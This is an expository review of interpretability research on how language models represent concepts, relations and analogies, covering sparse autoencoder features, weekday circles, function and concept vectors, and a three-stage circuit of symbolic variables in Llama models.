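In October 2023, Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that a sparse autoencoder could extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features. It reported features for cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields that responded to a name in many languages and also to images. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text and in pictures.

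Researchers named the feature after the examples that activated it most, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates it at all has nothing to do with the bridge. When strongly active, the feature represents the bridge abstractly, across languages and images, but its weak activity does not stand for the same concept.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The method was to work out which features passed a signal from the prompt to the answer. The model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison (2025) noted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Features tied to one language were mostly near the input and the output, while features shared between languages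 were mostly in the middle layers. Haiku had more shared features than even smaller models did.

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the features. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", they could replace the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", replace the features for "small" with those for "hot", or change the language, and the answer changed accordingly. The synonym features needed about four times their usual strength, and this figure was similar in each language. These interventions are stronger evidence than labels based on examples. Although the features came from a dictionary, the same change in the network had the same effect in several languages, so at least this relation is represented in a form that the languages share.

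Other concepts may be less independent of language. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well linear probes could read the day, month and year of a date from a model's activations, and compared this with the model's accuracy on questions about time. The two were generally most closely linked for years, especially in English and Chinese. This is probably because models place years along an ordered line but rely more on month names and separators for the day and month, and these vary with language and format. The evidence is correlational, since the study involved no intervention.

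The study of Haiku also found that the model reuses features between tasks. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. The second path relied on features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same features were active in text with no visible sum, including academic references. If a journal published volume 1 in 1960 and one volume a year after that, volume 36 came out in 1995. That year is 1959 + 36, so its last digit again requires adding 6 and 9. This kind of abstraction matters for analogy because arithmetic problems and bibliographies have almost no words in common.

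### Parallelograms and circles

Researchers have also looked for analogies in how features are arranged. In the best-known example, which comes from arithmetic with word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as that from "king" to "queen", so the four points form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for such shapes among sparse autoencoder features and at first found mostly noise. They then examined Gemma 2 2B's activations for pairs of words with a known relation, and those did not form clean parallelograms either.

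The explanation was that the activations also encoded properties irrelevant to the relation, called distractors. In the earliest layer, the direction along which activations varied most corresponded to word length. In an invented example, the first coordinate is the number of letters in a word, and the second rises by 3 from a country to its capital. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (−1, 3), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (−7, 3). The cosine between these steps is 0.66. Without the first coordinate, both steps are 3 and the cosine is 1.

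Li and colleagues removed distractors, the unrelated information in the activations, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. A relation may therefore be consistent even when its parallelism score is poor, because unrelated information in the same activation can lower the score. However, the labels guided what was removed, so the result shows that the activations contain a consistent step, but not that later layers isolate it in the same way.

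Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees, so adding two days to Sunday means turning about 103 degrees, to Tuesday. On a line, adding two days to Sunday would run off the end. They then tested the models on calendar arithmetic using 49 questions, such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months.

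They report evidence that some models use the circles to do these tasks. GPT-2 also had the circles but could not do the arithmetic. Having both circles is also not enough for an analogy between weeks and years. Moving to the next day is a turn of about 51 degrees and moving to the next month is a turn of 30, but the network might compute the two turns separately.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle is a continuous scale. Earlier work had suggested that positions between the days might represent times of day, with Monday evening lying towards Tuesday. At an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they moved the activation in equal steps along a smooth curve through the seven days, and they measured the effect at a late layer. The late activation changed little near each day and abruptly between days. They found the same seven stable regions,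 one around each day, when they measured how sensitive the network was to tiny changes in the activation.

Time of day was almost absent from the circle of days. When the clock time in a sentence varied, 99.8% of the resulting variation lay outside the plane of the circle. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and changing the time shifted a day by at most 6 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing an activation halfway towards the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, whereas pushing it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

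The network has seven separate concepts for the days of the week, arranged in calendar order, and the positions in between come from a curve researchers drew. The order held across tens of thousands of excerpts from web text. Different contexts shifted all seven days together without rotating them, so the step from Monday to Tuesday was much the same whatever text came before.

### The fractured representation hypothesis

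Shared features and tidy shapes may be exceptions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that standard training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if unrelated abilities interfere with each other. The paper compares such representations to software in which someone has copied the same function into many files with small differences. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and can vary it independently. A network whose representations are fractured across domains could lack a shared pattern for the fortress and the tumour.

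Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a researcher can draw the activity of each internal unit as a picture and see all of its behaviour at once. On a website called Picbreeder, people had bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, without a fixed target. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, until it drew an almost identical skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error.

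The two networks differed greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with other combinations of units and with weight changes in random directions, which makes it less likely that the trained network was equally orderly in a way they had missed.

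It is harder to tell whether the skull result applies to language models. The network was trained to reproduce a single image of a skull and saw every pixel of it, so it gained nothing by representing the skull's symmetry once rather than twice. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, so it benefits from learning regularities that apply widely. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave the question open.

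Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that it counts with one mechanism or that it has more patches for particular cases. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not the words in those positions in a sentence. The two tasks were not quite equivalent, though, because the sentence also had to remain grammatical.

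They also cite Claude Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59 as an example of fracture, because it combines rough heuristics instead of applying one general algorithm. But by their own definition, a fractured network uses separate mechanisms for the same thing in different contexts. Haiku used the same lookup features for sums and journal references, so that part of its method was not fractured in this sense.

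Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested the claim more directly in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They asked whether a language model stores a fact once or separately for each kind of question, such as open, fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 saved stages in the training of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model. If the model stored each fact only once, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model could not retrieve the fact in the other format, and the figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version.

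They then searched other trained models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that one fact needed in one format. For the official languages of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. The method favored sets specific to one format, so it would tend to overlook any store that the formats share. The sets were also only partly separate, as those for multiple-choice questions overlapped more with the others. Still, the large drops show that the model depended on parts specific to one format.

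Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to prevent fracture. The team includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two of the four people who proposed the hypothesis. They trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and trained the first both to do its task and to be easy to compress. Networks trained this way to draw pictures had more regular internal patterns. A two-layer transformer learning division with remainders went from memorising examples to solving new ones about 12 times faster in the median run. The results show that training can favour regular representations, but because all the networks were small, they do not show that large language models lack such representations.

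Sheppard and colleagues also weigh the evidence on large models. They treat the orderly arrangements for days, colours and counting as evidence against the hypothesis. They cite, as evidence for it, a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may form unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce. The study by Elhelo and colleagues is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, because capitals and official languages are among the best documented facts, and the models still relied on different components when the question changed form.

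## Relations as vectors

A model could store the capital of France separately for each form of question and still have a single representation of the relation "capital of", which links Paris to France and Tokyo to Japan. Researchers have looked for such representations since 2013, first in fixed word vectors and later inside language models.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

The parallelogram of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" dates from 2013, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues presented word2vec, a method that learns one fixed vector for each word from a large body of text. They used such steps to complete analogies: king − man + woman gives a point close to "queen". The usual procedure, as *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) describes it, completes "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" with the word

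$$b^* = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \cos(x,\ b + a^* - a).$$

By convention, the search skips the three input words. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) notes that this rule drastically improves scores. Without it, the method often returns one of the input words, according to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025).

A short calculation shows why. Suppose all the vectors have length one, and call the two steps $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$. The correct word $b^*$ beats $b$ itself only if

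$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - \cos(b, b^*).$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $o_b$. So if the two steps are equally long, their cosine (the parallelism score for the two pairs) must exceed 0.5. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) found that the steps it measured were not similar enough to pass. A cosine of 0.3 would fail, but it would still be far higher than the cosine of two random directions in several hundred dimensions. The vectors may therefore have encoded relations, but much less exactly than the test scores suggested.

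Skipping the input words can produce correct answers even when the steps have nothing in common. The step from "debug" to "debugging" is short, so adding it to "scream" lands near "scream". Because the search skips that word, it returns the nearest neighbour, which may well be "screaming". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) therefore proposed comparing the method with baselines that ignore the step. The rule can also exclude the best answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", a sensible answer is "doctor", but the search cannot return it. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) argues against calling a model biased for giving another word under this rule.

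*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* reports that the method also works less well as the words in an analogy become less similar, which suggests it would do poorly on analogies between distant domains.

### The same arithmetic inside language models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a similar mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer OpenAI model. Besides attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and adds a vector to the activation there. The researchers asked the model for the capital of Poland and decoded the activation after every layer as if that layer were the last. In layers 15 to 18 the most likely next word was "Poland". At layer 19 the feed-forward network added a vector that changed the prediction from the country to its capital,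 "Warsaw".

They then inserted that vector into a meaningless prompt that repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". This made "Beijing" the model's most likely next word. Across a list of countries, the vector moved the correct capital from about 10th place to about 3rd on average in the model's ranking of next words, and put it first in 21.3% of cases. The success rate was 53.5% for a vector that capitalises words and 7.8% for one that puts verbs into the past tense. These rates are modest, but each vector came from a single prompt and sometimes worked in a different one, so its effect did not depend entirely on the words that produced it.

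The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, and not, for example, between countries and their official languages. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but those for capital cities and past tenses had weaker effects. When the prompt already stated the capital of Poland, the model skipped the stage at which it predicted "Poland". Merullo and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks apply relations recalled from training, while attention heads copy answers already in the prompt.

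Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried word2vec arithmetic on activations from Llama 2 7B. An activation for "boat" encodes the word's spelling and grammar as well as its meaning, which can hide a consistent step, as word length did in the parallelograms of Gemma 2 2B. To isolate the meaning, they used attention heads that the same group had identified in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025). Token induction heads copy exact tokens from earlier text, and concept induction heads copy what a word means. When the group patched the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model's answer changed to the first prompt's concept but stayed in the same language.

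Two of a head's weight matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, determine what it copies from an activation. Feucht and colleagues summed their products over the 80 strongest concept heads,

$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h,$$

and multiplied each activation by $L$ before doing the arithmetic. They counted an answer as correct only if the right word was the nearest of all the words in the task, including the input words. Accuracy rose from 47% on raw activations to 80%, with Athens − Greece + China giving Beijing. For capitals, this was as good as the model's own accuracy after five examples in the prompt. Token heads did the same for spelling, where Feucht and colleagues report a rise from around 30% to around 80% on analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

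Li and colleagues had earlier used labels to decide which distracting information to remove from activations. Here the filter comes from the model's own weights, which is better evidence that the model processes meaning separately from spelling. The test was easier than word2vec's in one respect, because the candidates were only the words in one task, not a whole vocabulary. The filter also did not help with opposites.

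### Function vectors

Adding the same vector to word representations cannot turn each word into its opposite. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would lead back to the start, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ must be zero. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, then describe a single vector that does make a model produce antonyms. It works because it represents the task, not the difference between two words.

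They extracted it from in-context learning, in which a prompt lists examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", for instance, the model should answer "dirty". The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for a task $t$ and average the output of each attention head at the last position. Call this average $\bar{a}_t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples (hot → small, big → cold), so that they no longer illustrate a relation.
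3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace one head's output with $\bar{a}_t$, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

4. Average the effect over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages, $\mathcal{A}$. In GPT-J these were 10 of 448 heads.
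5. Sum their average outputs to get the function vector, $v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_t$.

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 3% to 11%, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.08. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later scored heads the same way on 37 tasks.

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a word but no examples, and added the vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the model. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a word in place of x, GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without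 the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

When Todd and colleagues added a function vector to a late layer, it had almost no effect. A vector that only encoded a step from one word to another should work there too, and the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found work best in later layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a computation in the middle layers, which explains how the same vector can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big". The vector also does more than make likely answers more likely. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% when they replaced the antonym vector with one built to favour the same top 100 words.

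Function vectors can sometimes form analogies between tasks. Given a list of countries, one task is to copy the first, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. Adding the vectors for copying the last and naming the capital of the first, then subtracting the vector for copying the first, should give a vector for naming the capital of the last. In GPT-J, this combined vector was 60% accurate, compared with 15% for a vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32% for the model with ten examples in the prompt. But for translating the last word into French, the combined vector was only 6% accurate, compared with 45% for the model with ten examples in the prompt.

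### One relation in three formats

Because function vectors worked in such varied text, many researchers took them to represent the relation itself. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, 2025). Their prompts illustrated three relations (antonym, category and translation) in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for antonyms were similar across languages, but those from multiple-choice prompts all grouped together, whatever the relation.

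This might have happened because the researchers had selected the heads using only English open-ended prompts. But when they repeated the patching for antonyms in all three formats, 89% of the top 100 heads stayed the same. They then ranked heads by RSA score, which is high when a head produces similar outputs for prompts that share a relation, whatever their format, and summed the outputs of the top-ranked heads to get a concept vector. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors grouped by relation even on prompts that the model answered wrongly.

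In February 2026, Opiełka and colleagues extended the study to seven relations, adding synonym, cause and effect, past tense and plural. They used the 1,050 prompts described earlier and added two Alibaba models, Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were very similar when they came from the same type of question, with an average cosine of 0.90, but nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones.

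Concept vectors grouped prompts by relation, while function vectors grouped them by format. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the concept-vector heads were chosen for grouping prompts by relation. The evidence about function vectors does not have this problem, and it held up in two checks. Some function-vector heads might handle only the mechanics of multiple choice, so the researchers kept only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format, and the vectors were still nearly orthogonal. They also had the model answer multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter, and the prompts still grouped by format.

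Next they compared the heads with the largest causal effect to those with the highest RSA scores. The table shows how many heads are in both groups. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random sets of 100 heads from the same model.

| Model | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
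| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The two rankings share almost none of their strongest heads. Further down, the overlap is small but about three to seven times what chance would give, probably in part because both kinds of head sit in similar layers. Most heads have a causal effect close to zero, so their order in the lower part of the ranking by causal effect means little.

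Patching across formats gave the same division. The researchers took head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into shuffled prompts in another, for all six combinations. Each time, one to four of the top five heads were function-vector heads and none was a concept-vector head. This complicates the idea that function vectors belong to one format. Replacing a single head's output with its average from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by up to 23 percentage points, so later layers can evidently use activations from both formats even though they point in different directions. Patching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts gave a gain of at most 2 points.

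Patching replaces one head at a time, so it would miss a group of heads that matter only together. The researchers also looked only for heads that encode all seven relations, so they could have missed a head specialised in, say, causes. Each of the seven relations links one word or short phrase to another, so they are much simpler than the connected systems of relations in Gentner's theory.

### Steering with "salty"

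Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using ambiguous prompts. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two examples of English-to-French translation, and ended with a new word. Without an added vector, the models tended to translate the new word. The researchers then added an antonym vector to the activation at the last position to see whether the answer would switch to the English antonym.

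In one such prompt, the new word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word *salé*, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, for vectors taken from different prompts.

| Source of the antonym vector | Gains with the function vector | Gains with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16, "bland" +6 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8, "bland" +3 |
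| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27, "frais" +5 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9, "bland" +3 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12, "bland" +4 |

The function vector from English prompts raised "sweet" to about 58%, the highest of the six results. The one from French prompts carried over the language as well as the antonym relation. It favoured "su" and "dou", which are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both French for "sweet". "Sweet" itself was not among the five largest gains, and the smallest of those was 3 points, so it cannot have risen much above 5%. The multiple-choice vector mostly made the model print an opening bracket, which is how answers to those questions begin, and "sweet" stayed near 2%. With the concept vectors from the same three formats, "sweet" reached about 51%, 56% and 37%, respectively.

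On average over many prompts, function vectors produced larger gains when the formats matched, while concept vectors produced smaller gains that varied less between formats. In another experiment, which mixed Spanish words with translations into English, concept vectors from English prompts led the model to the Spanish antonym. The vectors therefore encoded "opposite", and the rest of the prompt determined the language.

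The size of these effects depends on the steering strength and number of heads, which the researchers chose for each model using antonym prompts. This choice favours an antonym example like "salty". In the 2025 version, concept vectors built from three heads using multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect.

Concept vectors had little effect in either version of Llama 3.1 when the prompt contained no examples. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues reported that function vectors made the 70-billion-parameter model perform the task 58% of the time when given only a word, compared with 2% for concept vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 14%. The researchers suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced. They propose that concept heads may detect a relation and pass it on to function-vector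 heads, which carry it out, or may be a backup that the model rarely needs. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, the most abstract representation of a relation was not the main source of the answers. This resembles a network having a shared pattern for the fortress and the tumour that does not affect its output, although the steering results show that the pattern can influence the output once the relation is active. Other abstract representations may play a larger role, such as those in symbol abstraction heads, which represent an item's place in a pattern.

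### "Previous" and "next"

In the 2025 version, Opiełka and colleagues also tested the relations "next" and "previous" and found no shared representation for either. They tested each in three tasks. In one, the model continued lists it knew from training, such as Monday → Tuesday or seven → eight. In the other two, they gave the model a row of words or letters mixed with dots and an asterisk, and the answer was the nearest word or letter after the asterisk (for "next") or before it (for "previous"). For the row "star code * . . dense light .", the next word is "dense".

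No attention head had an RSA score above 0.16 for these relations, while the best head for antonyms, categories and translation scored 0.75. The maximum possible score does not explain the gap, since it is about 0.82 with three equally common relations and about 0.87 with two. The concept vectors grouped instead by the list that an item belonged to, or by whether the items were words or letters. Yet Llama 3.1 70B was 98% accurate on the known lists and 62% on the rows with asterisks. The researchers conclude that the model solves these tasks without a general concept of "next".

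Opiełka and colleagues linked this to letter-string analogies, puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter introduced. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ghi" should change to "ghj". Someone who understands "next" can also solve the puzzle with a made-up alphabet printed in the prompt. Given one worked example, Llama 3.1 70B solved 35% of the puzzles with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters swapped and none after ten or more changes. With an alphabet of symbols it solved 15%, where guessing would give 10%. Its concept vectors also formed a separate group for each task, so the model represented "next" differently in letter strings and in lists of weekdays or letters. The researchers conclude that models struggle to generalise to new domains without reusable abstract concepts.

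The low accuracy is better supported than that explanation. The researchers used only 20 prompts per alphabet, and the model did poorly even with the normal one. They found no representation of "next" to intervene on, so the link between the missing representation and the failures is a correlation.

"Next" may also be a harder test than "antonym" for reasons unrelated to abstraction. Tuesday has to come from memory, while the word after an asterisk is in the prompt, and Merullo and colleagues found that models handle these two cases with different components. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiple-choice antonyms are in the prompt too, and concept vectors still grouped them with open-ended ones. More seriously, the method may be unable to detect the representation. It compares the directions of head outputs, while models arrange weekdays and months in circles, where moving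 on by one is a rotation. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a nonlinear representation of "next". The 2026 paper leaves out both relations, so it does not show whether the Qwen models have the same gap.

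## Roles as variables, and mapping one domain onto another

A vector for "antonym" links one word to another. An analogy between whole systems also needs roles, because it matters which thing does what. "The planet revolves around the sun" becomes false if the planet and the sun are swapped. A role is a place in a relation that different things can fill, such as "the body that revolves". If a network represents a role the same way whatever fills it, the role works like a variable in algebra, and the thing that fills it is the value. The planet and the electron would then be two values of one variable, and mapping the solar system onto the atom would mean pairing the things that are values of the same variable.

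### A three-stage circuit for simple patterns

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables of this kind in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model patterns made of random word fragments. In an ABA pattern the first and third items match, and in an ABB pattern the second and third match. Each prompt had two complete examples followed by an unfinished one. For example, after "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", the correct continuation of "ks ^ ixe ^" is "ks".

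The fragments are arbitrary, so nothing the model has learned about "ks" or "ixe" helps here. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly. Gary Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, as evidence that human thought manipulates symbols.

An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value it copies from that position. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head handle the prompt above in turn.

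1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act on the last item of each complete example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value there mostly encodes a place in the example ("first item") and not the fragment itself. The head therefore writes something like "same as the first item" into the activation, and this is the variable A. At the second "ptest" it writes the same thing, although the two fragments have nothing in common.
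2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act on the final "^", where the model has to predict the next item. They attend to the last items of the two complete examples, find A in both places and copy it. The activation at the final position now encodes that the next item is an A, but not yet which fragment that is.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, use A as the query. It matches the key of the first item in the unfinished example, where the value is the fragment "ks". The head copies "ks", and the model outputs it.

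If the examples had followed the ABB pattern, the early heads would have written B, and the same later steps would have led to "ixe".

The last step works only if the activation at "ks" already carries the label A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model attaches this label through a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt described, in which a model adds the same identifying vector to things that belong together. The idea for the early heads came from the abstractor, a modified transformer that Altabaa and colleagues designed for learning relations. Its values are a fixed set of learned vectors that do not depend on the input words, so its output reflects only how the words relate to each other. Llama has no such constraint built in, so if its early heads work the same way, they learned to do so in training.

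### Testing the circuit

Yang and colleagues tested the proposal by activation patching, with prompts built so that variables and fragments could change independently.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, last pair swapped | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

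The first two prompts have the same answer, and their complete examples end in the same fragments. If a head only copies fragments, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If the head encodes the variable, the patch replaces A with B, and the model's answer should shift from "ks" towards "ixe". Patching the last items of the complete examples tests for symbol abstraction heads, and patching the final position tests for symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads, the researchers patched the final position from the third prompt into the first, which keeps the pattern and changes the fragment.

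They measured the effect with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If $y$ is the original answer, $y^*$ the answer expected after patching, and $f$ and $f^*$ the logits before and after, the score is

$$s = \big(f^*[y^*] - f^*[y]\big) - \big(f[y^*] - f[y]\big).$$

Suppose patching a head lowers the logit of "ks" from 12 to 11 and raises that of "ixe" from 9 to 10. The "ixe" logit minus the "ks" logit rises from −3 to −1, so the score is 2, even though the model still answers "ks". A positive score therefore shows that a head shifts the logits toward the expected answer, but not that the head alone can change the answer.

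A small share of the heads had scores significantly above zero. Those that passed the test for symbol abstraction were in early layers, those that passed for symbolic induction were in middle layers, and those that passed for retrieval were in late layers, with little overlap between the three sets. The attention patterns also fitted these roles, as the early heads attended from the third item mainly to the first in ABA examples and mainly to the second in ABB examples.

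The researchers used RSA to determine what the heads' outputs encode. They correlated the similarities between outputs with two ideal patterns, one in which outputs match when the variable is the same and one in which they match when the fragment is the same. They used Pearson's correlation, so their results are not comparable with the RSA scores of Opiełka and colleagues.

| Type of head | Match with the variable pattern | Match with the fragment pattern |
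|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the early heads are not purely abstract, since they still carry some information about the fragments, but the variable has its own direction within them. A linear probe trained to tell A from B with one set of fragments was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different fragments, for both the early and the middle heads. Under the proposal, the keys of the symbol abstraction heads should encode the fragments, so that identical ones match, but they resembled the variable pattern (0.62) more than the fragment pattern (0.22).

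Finally, the researchers switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. So the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, though it applies to one task in one prompt format.

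The format matters because the symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors, which differ between question formats. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.86 with function vector scores, but at only 0.11 with scores for ordinary induction heads, which repeat literal sequences. Yang and colleagues changed the fragments but always separated them with "^". Their variables are abstract across the things that fill a role, but the study leaves open whether the same variables would hold if the prompt presented the pattern differently.

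### Other models and harder tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more open models, for a total of 13: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Google's Gemma 2, four of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. With ten complete examples in the prompt, every model except the GPT-2 ones was almost perfectly accurate and had significant heads of all three types. The GPT-2 models did poorly. They had significant heads for symbolic induction and retrieval, but very few for symbol abstraction on ABA prompts and none on ABB prompts.

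Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may need a large enough model or enough training data. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma 2 2B has all three types and is not much bigger than the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

They also found the three stages in Llama 3.1 70B when it solved two kinds of analogy. In letter strings, the model had to infer from two examples whether the last letter moves forward ("i j k" to "i j l") or the first moves back ("j k l" to "i k l"). It was 99% accurate when the last letter moved and 82% when the first did. Both are far better than the 35% that Opiełka and colleagues reported for the normal alphabet, probably because each prompt had two examples and only one kind of change. In word pairs, the model had to continue a pattern of synonyms or antonyms.

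The individual heads were less general than the three-stage pattern. The table shows how well the heads' scores for one relation predicted their scores for the other relation in the same task.

| Type of head | ABA and ABB | Next and previous letter | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

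Scores for symbolic induction were negatively correlated between synonyms and antonyms, so the heads that did this job for one relation tended not to do it for the other. Scores for symbol abstraction were almost uncorrelated between word pairs and the other two tasks (0.08 in both cases). The model seems to reuse the same strategy with partly different components each time, rather than rely on one general mechanism for representing roles. Its representations are still some way from fully fractured, because within each task the variables carry over to new items. But evidence for variables in one task is only weak evidence that the same variables are available in another.

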